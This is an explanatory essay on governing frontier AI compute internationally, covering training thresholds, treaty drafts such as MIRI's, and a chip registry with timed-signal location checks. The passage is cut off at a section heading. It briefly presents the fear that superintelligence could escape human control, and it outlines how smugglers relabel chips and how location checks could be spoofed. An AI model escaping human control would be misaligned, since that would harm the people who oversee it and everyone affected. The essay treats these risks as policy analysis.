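# Could an international body govern the computing power behind frontier AI?

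## What is frontier AI compute, and why might it be governed internationally?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build them by running enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialised chips. "Compute" refers both to that computing power and to the chips that supply it. Compute governance is the idea that a public authority can influence AI through this hardware, for example by recording the chips, checking what their owners do with them, or limiting how many one owner may hold. So far national governments and the European Union have done nearly all of it, chiefly through reporting duties and export controls (rules that require permission to sell listed goods abroad). An international version would give some of these tasks to a treaty organisation or the United Nations, roughly as the International Atomic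 Energy Agency tracks nuclear material.

### Chips, data centres and FLOP

A frontier model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images and other data and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. In inference, the developer or a customer runs the finished model, and each answer requires more arithmetic. Both phases consist mostly of multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel, so developers use processors with thousands of small arithmetic units. The first of these were graphics chips for video games. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the present era of AI to the adoption of these chips around 2010 to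 2012. Today's AI chips are made for data centres, where thousands of them sit in racks in one building, connected by fast cables and cooled by heavy equipment.

Analysts measure the size of a computing job in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. A data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents may therefore hold far fewer physical chips.

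Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so assume that they average 40% of their peak speed. The duration is then

seconds = 10^26 ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4)

With 100,000 H100s, this would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 it would take about 290 days, and with a single H100 almost 8,000 years. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the power demand of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, which implies about 100 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of that class existed worldwide in 2023, though the building boom since then has surely raised the number.

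The compute used in frontier training runs has grown fast. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, ten thousand times as much as the earlier GPT-2, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. If that is right, only a handful of companies could afford frontier training, and a regulator would need to monitor only those companies.

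### Why regulators look at compute

An AI model also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than these inputs because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and its supply chain is concentrated. Much of the later literature starts from this argument, including *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose scientists advise the UN but do not speak for it.

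Frontier AI compute is detectable because it requires large clusters. A cluster that draws 100 megawatts needs power lines, cooling equipment and a building of matching size. Smaller clusters are harder to detect, which matters more if dangerous models come to need less hardware.

Computing power is what economists call excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. While one user occupies the chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. It is harder to keep people from using data and algorithms, since anyone can copy a published method at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The power to exclude users from chips lies with the company that owns them and the state where they are located, so an international body would have this power only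 if both passed it on.

Officials can measure compute by counting chips, since each type of chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. Talent has no similar measure, and citation counts are a poor guide to what a research team can build. Establishing how much compute went into a particular AI model is harder than establishing how much a building contains. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for measuring a model's compute are not yet fully standard.

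They rate compute "high" on all four properties. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the contrast with the finished model is hard to dispute. Trained weights are a file that a developer can publish or a thief can copy, and a single copy runs on a modest number of chips. They want rules on development as well as on use mainly because a regulator who waits until deployment cannot expect to find every copy.

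### Who makes the chips

The supply chain matters to the case for international governance because a regulator who knows where every chip is made has less searching to do later. Production starts with a design, usually from Nvidia, Google, AMD or Amazon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. For the finest circuits, it depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the processor, where they hold data and supply it at great speed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), three firms make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Finally, TSMC joins the processor and memory in a process called advanced packaging.

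Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI's inputs, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chip fabrication at about 90%. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including simple chips, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59.

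An inspector would find it easier to track AI chips through memory and packaging than through processor wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Tracking memory and packaging would therefore cover nearly all AI chips and little else. Most of the wafers went into phones, personal computers and other products, so an inspector tracking them would have to sort AI chips from a much larger flow.

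None of this is certain to last. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, by Epoch AI's count, before a new round of US export controls nearly closed that market. This is good evidence that governments can use the bottleneck to restrict supply. The controls also gave China a reason to build its own supply, and Sastry and colleagues list such decoupling among the risks of compute governance. The Chinese firm CXMT had 9% of world revenue from DRAM, the general class of memory used to make high-bandwidth stacks, in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7% a quarter earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). These figures don't show CXMT's share of high-bandwidth memory, and the Counterpoint Research analysts who compiled them thought the firm might slip back as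 the Korean firms' newest stacks reached the market. But another Counterpoint analyst, in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026), said the question was when, not how, CXMT would join the three leaders in memory.

Because the chip supply chain is so concentrated, a body tracking chips from the factory would need the consent of a few governments before almost any others. These are the United States, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations.

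### What a compute threshold measures

Most rules and proposals for frontier AI define which projects they cover with a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a duty or a ban applies. The threshold can be set in total FLOP, which applies to a training run, or in FLOP per second, which applies to a cluster of chips regardless of how the owner uses it. The choice matters because a limit on cluster size alone slows a project down without preventing it. In the worked example, a developer with 10,000 chips can finish the same 10^26 FLOP run as a rival with 100,000 by taking longer.

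The EU and the US have both set regulatory thresholds based on the total FLOP used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are presumed to pose systemic risk, and their developers have extra obligations unless they show otherwise. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

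Regulating compute is an indirect way to regulate dangerous capabilities. Belfield concedes that regulating capabilities themselves would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then someone may have stolen it. They know how much compute they plan to use before training starts. A compute threshold also exempts small firms and universities, which cannot afford to cross it.

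Lawyers have long used rules like this. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a 55 mph speed limit works better than an order to drive safely, even though some fast driving is safe and some slow driving is not. It also describes how such a rule failed in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbade states to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, which kept it within the treaty's wording. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on better wording until 1979.

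Compute is an imperfect measure of danger for several reasons. One is that algorithms improve, so a later model can match an earlier one with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* uses this fall in required compute as one of its measures of progress. If, for illustration, the requirement halved every year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^24 after five years, and the 10,000-chip cluster would reach it in nine days instead of 290.

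Proposals differ on whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield describes the 10^26 figure as one that should rise, so that it continues to catch only the few largest projects. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a treaty threshold must fall, so that it continues to cover the same dangerous capabilities. Both are right for their own purposes, so negotiators would have to choose between those purposes before they debated a number.

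Developers can also add capability without a large new training run. *Beyond Training (2026)* discusses Pistillo and Villalobos's list of ways to reach frontier performance while staying below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model (train it a little further on selected data), reuse parts of other models, enlarge an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of compute for inference, the stage when a model works on a problem. The last is the hardest for current law to address, because none of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* examines imposes any obligation on inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling (2025)* cites a report that inference already uses about four times as much compute as training, and expects inference's share to grow.

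Researchers disagree about whether and how to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy (2025)*, a position paper, reports that some favour thresholds if legislators design them well, others would drop them as a poor proxy for risk, and a middle group would use them only alongside more direct measures such as capability tests. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat them as an initial filter to identify models for further scrutiny. That seems the most defensible use. If a filter is set badly, some developers do needless paperwork and some models escape testing. If the threshold instead separates lawful projects from forbidden ones, as in several treaty drafts, developers have a strong incentive to engineer models that stay just below it, and the treaty can fail at its main task even if everyone complies.

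### Why national rules might not be enough

A government can apply all of this at home on its own. The first argument for international governance is that AI can cause harm across borders. Companies train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others, so the people at risk may have no say over the rules that governed its development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* lists three further difficulties: firms may relocate to escape strict rules, some states have far less capacity to regulate than others, and incompatible national standards split markets or weaken safety measures.

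Relocation is a particular worry with compute because developers can rent chips over the internet from cloud companies without moving any hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can avoid checks based on a chip's location by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. The policy paper *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* similarly says that the United States might push cloud customers towards less regulated countries if it acted alone.

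International rules have drawbacks too. They limit national sovereignty, leave less room to experiment, and can take years to negotiate among governments that want different things, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says. They are therefore worth pursuing only for the parts of compute governance where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) assesses each of nine policy areas against four considerations: cross-border effects, relocation, uneven capacity and compatible standards. It finds strong benefits from internationalising the oversight of compute providers, the companies that own data centres and rent out their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what such oversight could involve. Providers would secure the systems they host, keep records,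 verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. They already hold much of the non-confidential information that shows whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one.

For the distribution of chips, Dennis and colleagues found the benefits lower or mixed. This may be because a few states already control the supply and can restrict it without a universal agreement, whereas a cloud customer can easily switch to a provider in another country. The finding suggests that the general case for cooperation does not automatically support a world registry of chips. But it is not decisive, because the four considerations cover only states' ordinary reasons for aligning their regulations. Rivals who had agreed to limit their most powerful AI projects would have a different reason to track chips together, because neither would trust the other to report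 its own total accurately.

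## What would a treaty on AI compute require?

A treaty between rival states to limit their most powerful AI projects would need to specify which projects it covers, who may grant exceptions, and what happens when a state cheats or leaves. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such treaties since 2023. Most set a compute threshold, but they differ on what should happen above it. Some would ban large training runs, some would require a licence for each one, and some would let developers continue until evaluators tell them to stop.

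### The main drafts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most complete treaty text, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and fears that artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) would escape human control and could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, and forbid research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train.

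The United States and China would run the organisation through an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and pay the regular budget. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Other states would have to join to own or operate large numbers of AI chips, but would get no vote unless the council admitted them.

Other proposals are less detailed or leave more to national governments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a UN treaty, drafted with Akash Wasil, that is built around one main ban. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) also calls for a hard cap on training compute, and for a rate limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button", a set of controls on chips, supply chains and trade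 that could stop training runs above a threshold to be chosen later. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to oversee national regulators. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the earlier proposals and recommends a treaty that would let government evaluators pause a project.

The drafts also differ on punishment. Belfield relies mainly on a companion Secure Chips Agreement, which would deny chips to states without certified regulation. Scher and colleagues go much further and would let any member, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware in another country, whether or not it had joined. The other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and many lawyers would deny that a training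 run is one. A promise among members also cannot take away the rights of states that never joined. Scher and colleagues answer that similar treaties leave such threats implicit. They argue that writing the threats down deters cheating and allows the treaty to limit the use of force, for example by prohibiting annexation.

### The thresholds in chips and days

Scholefield and colleagues collected the thresholds in earlier proposals, including Miotti's, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, a certification scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues, and the programme of the campaign group PauseAI. The table adds the figures from Scher and colleagues and shows how long different clusters would take to reach each threshold, assuming as before that an H100 averages 40% of 10^15 operations per second.

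| Training FLOP | What happens above this level | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti: regulation begins | 2 days | 42 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues: advance approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues: ban on further training of models that predate the treaty. Bilge: only a joint international laboratory may proceed | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
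| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues: ban on training. Trager and colleagues: regulation begins. Miotti: only a joint international laboratory may proceed | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | PauseAI: regulation begins | 50 years | 10 months | 3 days |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | Bilge: ban on training | 124 years | 2 years | 7 days |

The table omits Al Ramiah and colleagues because they propose no ban. They mention 10^25 FLOP only as a figure that regulatory proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny.

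These numbers are low. GPT-4 used about twenty times as much compute as Scher and colleagues would allow, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s would cross their limit within a working day. Under their treaty, new general-purpose models would have to be smaller than the leading ones of 2023, although people could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The ban would therefore restrict start-ups and some universities, which the thresholds in current law are meant to spare.

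Scher and colleagues also set a limit on hardware. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. They chose 16 partly because an unmonitored cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Their estimate is shorter than the five years in the table because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise number format in which an H100 works twice as fast.

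A treaty would therefore have to define an operation and specify which operations count. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has a broader rule that includes the computation used to prepare the training data, even when another AI model produced that data. Suppose a developer spends 10^25 FLOP running an old model to write practice problems, then trains a new model on them with 10^23 FLOP. Under Aguirre's rule, the run is far over a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Under Scher and colleagues' draft definition, only the training seems to count. The broader rule closes this loophole, but an inspector would have to trace the history of every dataset.

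### A standing cap

A standing cap makes the most sense if nobody can recognise a dangerous training run in advance. MIRI researchers say that no one knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Developers can use the size of a run to predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but predicting its real abilities from that score is much harder. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. Officials enforcing a cap would not need to predict a model's abilities, because they would only have to count operations.

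A cap chosen without knowing how much compute a superintelligence needs is arbitrary, and might block decades of useful AI while still being too high. The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI lets the technical body exempt medical, self-driving and safety work, even above the cap. They concede that they would be gambling on 10^24 FLOP being too little for a superintelligence. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where not knowing the distance is a reason to brake. The comparison is persuasive to someone who already thinks the danger is real and may be close. Scher and colleagues start from an extinction risk of around 10%, which they attribute to many experts, and a government that put the figure much lower would have little reason to accept the cap.

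Better algorithms are a bigger problem for the cap than where to set it, because they let developers build stronger models without exceeding it. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips, with treaty members interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and penalising violations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, which makes this more feasible than it sounds, but they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The cap would depend on governments' ability to police research, which is much harder than counting chips, even though a cap looks like the easiest design to verify.

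A cap on training also does nothing about dangerous models that already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if such models exist, governance would have to focus on inference. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because, as of August 2025, running existing models did not seem able to advance superintelligence research much. AI has improved greatly since then, so negotiators should run new tests before relying on that judgement. A rate limit like the one in *Keep the Future Human* might partly address the risk from existing models.

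### A licence for each large run

Licensing assumes that a competent regulator can tell from a developer's plans whether a training run is safe enough. In Belfield's version, a company would notify its government of a planned frontier run, then submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, it might need approval before starting, as a rocket company does before a launch. Regulators could also require tests during training and refuse permission to release the finished model.

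National authorities would issue these approvals. Belfield's International AI Agency would bring their rules into line and monitor how states apply them, while also promoting research and sharing the benefits of AI. It would grow in five phases:

1. Governments run the first evaluations of frontier models.
2. They strengthen the international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test such models.
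3. They negotiate common safeguards at the AI summits.
4. The agency starts to monitor compliance.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

This proposal is the easiest to start, because its first phases use institutions that already exist. But the network Belfield describes consists of the United States, its allies and partners such as Singapore, so China would be joining an agency others had designed.

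The main objection is that the licence depends on a forecast nobody can make. Scher and colleagues argue that no regulator or standards body knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow human values, so none can certify that a developer has done it. Belfield's answer is to use several checks, so that a mistake made before training can still be caught before release. This is a good answer for risks from customers misusing a model, but a weaker one if someone steals the model during training or if it causes harm inside the company.

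Some advocates of licensing put the burden of proof on the developer. Miotti and Wasil would ideally require developers to prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions but, as Scholefield and colleagues report, they acknowledge that this is not possible in practice. A regulator would therefore have to either reject every application or approve projects on weak evidence.

Licensing also takes a great deal of work if the threshold is low. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A company with 1,000 H100s could finish three of the smallest such runs in a day. The draft allows a presumption of approval for safe categories of work, but the inspectors would soon fall behind unless they used it generously. Each country could also block the other's medium-sized projects one by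 one.

Bilge and Miotti would reserve the largest runs for a single international laboratory. States will ask why they may not do runs of that size at home if they are safe, and if they are unsafe, the laboratory should not do them either. The best reply is probably that a laboratory without rivals could go slowly, but its members would have to agree on the pace.

### A pause when evaluators find danger

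Scholefield and colleagues propose letting development continue by default. Above a compute threshold, developers would submit to audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. This approach would restrict development much less than a cap if most large models turn out to be harmless, but it requires evaluators to recognise a dangerous model while there is still time to act.

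Scholefield and colleagues' own review contains strong evidence that evaluators cannot yet do this reliably. Small changes in the wording of a test can change the result, and nobody can list every way in which a model might cause harm. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The review also cites Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably cannot help anyone build a weapon, but a model that passes may still be of little use to a novice. Evaluators would often have a worrying result that the developer could plausibly dispute, just when a pause would be most expensive. Righetti suggests tests that would convince sceptics, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon with AI assistance.

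Scholefield and colleagues propose combining model tests with the other audits, starting with measures that are ready now while the science improves. Security and management audits are routine in the nuclear industry and would probably catch careless companies, but they would not reveal an unexpected ability in a model built by a careful one. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore prefer compute as the trigger for a pause, and would use evaluations only to help adjust the threshold.

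Governments would also have to accept one another's model evaluations, since an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country. Britain and the United States have already tested models together, but accepting each other's results would be a lot to ask of Washington and Beijing, since each would be trusting the other to halt its own national champion.

A treaty would also need to say how a pause ends. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems already in operation, finds that current provisions almost entirely neglect how to restart them in stages as evidence comes in. If a treaty had the same gap, companies would fight every pause as though it were permanent, and evaluators might hesitate to order one. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their much longer halt, though they leave the exact terms open. One is a record over many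 years of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Turning any of these drafts into law would begin with negotiation, which Scher and colleagues expect to happen in stages. The American and Chinese leaders would first make a joint declaration. Their governments would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and notify each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come only after both sides had tested ways to check them. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the full agreement does not yet exist.

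States could also start with a more limited treaty by adopting a framework convention. They would first agree on principles and institutions, then add detailed duties in later protocols, as they did with climate change. Villalobos and Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend this for AI because governments could make firm promises where they agree and vague ones where they do not. States might never adopt the protocols, however. To reduce that risk, Villalobos and Maas would list the protocols in the convention, with dates for negotiating them.

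A state must normally ratify a treaty under its own constitution, as well as sign it, before the treaty binds it. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, so 34 senators can block a treaty when all 100 vote. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it.

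American presidents often avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, either on their own authority or with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. An agreement on the president's authority alone would be enough for hotlines and exchanges of information, but a later president could easily abandon it. A compute cap or licensing system would still need Congress, because the president's agreement could not by itself give officials the power to make companies declare their chips, admit foreign inspectors and stop profitable projects. Scher and colleagues note that Congress passed a special law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms. They add that the government might have to compensate owners if it seized their chips.

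A treaty must also state when it takes effect. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives members 120 days from entry into force to locate and register their larger chip clusters, but it has no article on ratification or on what brings the treaty into force. This is a serious omission, because a badly chosen rule can prevent a treaty from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, so a single refusal can keep it out of force. A compute treaty that required ratification by every state with AI chips would run the same risk, while one that took effect with only a few small states would limit very little. Since the United States and China lead in frontier AI, the treaty should probably require at least those two to ratify before it takes effect, with others joining afterwards.

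The treaty would also need Taiwan's cooperation, but Taiwan could not easily sign as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. A similar arrangement could cover chip factories if China tolerated it.

### Changing the thresholds

A threshold written into the treaty itself would go out of date quickly. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and they think the recent trend is faster. At the threefold rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match a present-day run of 10^26 in a little over four years. Negotiation and ratification could easily take half that time. The threshold could also become too strict, if research restrictions worked or if models of a certain size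 proved harmless, and the treaty would then needlessly block useful work.

Formal amendment is too slow to correct this. States have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty, both from the 1960s. The usual solution is to put technical details in an annex, which members can change by a simpler procedure. Scher and colleagues say that many of their numbers belong in annexes and are in the main text only to make the proposal concrete.

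Someone must still decide on the new threshold. Miotti and Wasil would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel and point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval. Under their proposed rule, the panel would run a broad set of tests on new models and, when one matched earlier performance with less compute, lower the threshold accordingly. This would tie the threshold to evidence, but developers might hide their best results to avoid tighter limits.

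Scher and colleagues propose the fastest procedure for changing a threshold. Their director-general could change one immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. Thirty days is long enough to stop a newly discovered training run. But the old threshold would return if the two countries disagreed about the danger, and they are likely to disagree whenever one of them is ahead. Removing the veto would solve that problem, but neither government is likely to let an international official shut down part of its AI industry indefinitely.

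Amendments to the main text would take effect as soon as the Executive Council agreed on them. Members outside the council could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not reject an amendment. Under international law, an amendment usually binds only the states that accept it. Scher and colleagues' version is quicker, but every other member would be agreeing in advance to whatever changes the United States and China later made. Middle powers would have good reason to demand a vote on amendments before they ratified the treaty.

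### Withdrawal

Most arms control treaties let a state leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. Scher and colleagues also choose a year, but notice alone would give little protection because, by the earlier calculation, a state with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The other members therefore also need some assurance about what happens to the chips.

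Their draft therefore requires a departing state to remove its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or make them permanently unusable, under supervision. If it later tried to build superintelligence, it would face the same sabotage or military action as any other outsider. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these conditions go further than any they readily found in earlier treaties. They also mention North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

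It is hard to see how anyone would enforce this clause against the United States or China. A superpower determined to leave would keep its data centres, and the other members would have to accept that or threaten war. The clause might still work against smaller states, especially those that depend on imported chips. It could also discourage the two superpowers from joining, since a government that doubts the treaty will last has reason to avoid one that would take away its AI industry if it left. Scher and colleagues list stronger guarantees, such as moving important data centres to third countries or fitting chips with locks that several governments must renew, but leave them out of the draft in favour of minimal deterrents.

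## How would a registry of AI chips work, and what would it miss?

Members of a compute treaty could not enforce any of these limits without knowing who has the chips. A chip registry would record each AI chip's identity, owner and location, and owners would have to update the record whenever they sold or moved a chip. No international registry exists. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system for new chips, in which officials would follow each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility, and would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else. A full registry would also have to record when owners resell, repair or scrap chips.

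### One chip from factory to scrap

If Nvidia designed a chip, TSMC made it and a Malaysian cloud company bought it, the chip's record would start when TSMC tested the finished processor. Each recent AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that lets it prove its identity without revealing the key. The registry would store the matching public key with the serial number, because a smuggler can print a serial number on a different chip.

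TSMC would report how many processors it cut from each wafer, how many worked and what happened to the rest. Suppose 1,000 wafers hold 60 processors each, and 42,000 processors enter the registry. TSMC would then have to show that it destroyed the other 18,000 or sold them as lower-grade products.

Officials can separately check the registry against memory shipments. An H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a million H100s need five million stacks. If the memory makers report sending 5.5 million to the packaging plant, someone has to explain the extra half million, which would be enough for 100,000 unregistered chips. Many would be spares or faulty parts. But the memory makers and TSMC are separate companies, mostly in different countries, so they could hide a large batch only by coordinating false reports.

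Nvidia would report the sale. Its immediate customer may be a company that assembles servers rather than the company that will use them, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. The assembler would report receiving the chip and sending it on, and the Malaysian company would report the building where it installed the chip. Getting from sale to installation can take months. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running, according to an Epoch AI estimate that assumes a three-month delay. The remaining fifth would have been somewhere between the chipmaker and a working data centre.

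Smugglers usually take advantage of this stage. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes their method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into Malaysia or another third country. Someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. To prevent this, a registry could hold the seller responsible for each chip until an independent check confirmed that it had reached the buyer's site. The same rule could apply if the buyer later resold the chip.

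Repairs and scrapping need close scrutiny because a dishonest owner could report working chips as broken and sell them. If 5% of chips failed each year, to take an illustrative figure, the owner of a 100,000-chip cluster could divert 5,000 chips this way. The repair workshop would have to confirm each chip's identity, and any replacement would get its own record. When a chip was scrapped, an inspector or licensed recycler would check its key, if it still worked, and watch the processor being crushed.

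### Checking a location with timed signals

The registry would contain only what owners reported. To check it without visiting every site, officials could use timed signals. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so

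maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, but it could be in Malaysia, Indonesia or southern Thailand. A determined state might use radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 km, which would still exclude the mainland.

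The method is hard to fool because someone cheating can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner points out that added delay only widens the area where the chip might be, which should arouse suspicion. Even without cheating, chips will often look further away than they are, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. Measurements from several landmark servers narrow the area.

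IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges timed signals less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and recommends combining them with a central registry. GPS signals are also too weak to get through data-centre walls. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the best practical accuracy for timed signals is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there would need an answer from a chip within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China.

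The cost is small. Transformer reports IAPS estimates of under $1 million for the software update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, less than the price of 500 H100s.

A successful check proves only that a device with the chip's key is inside the circle. If an attacker extracted the key, a computer in Malaysia could respond in place of a chip in China. The check also cannot show who is using the chip, and The Standard reports that some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

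A missing response is harder to interpret. The chip may be broken, unplugged, in transit or stolen, or a state may be keeping it off the network to hide a project. The registry would need a deadline for explaining missing responses, and an inspection if the explanation was poor.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm that they are still together. This would reveal the theft of a few servers from a large cluster, but not the cluster's location.

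### How many chips there are, and how many go astray

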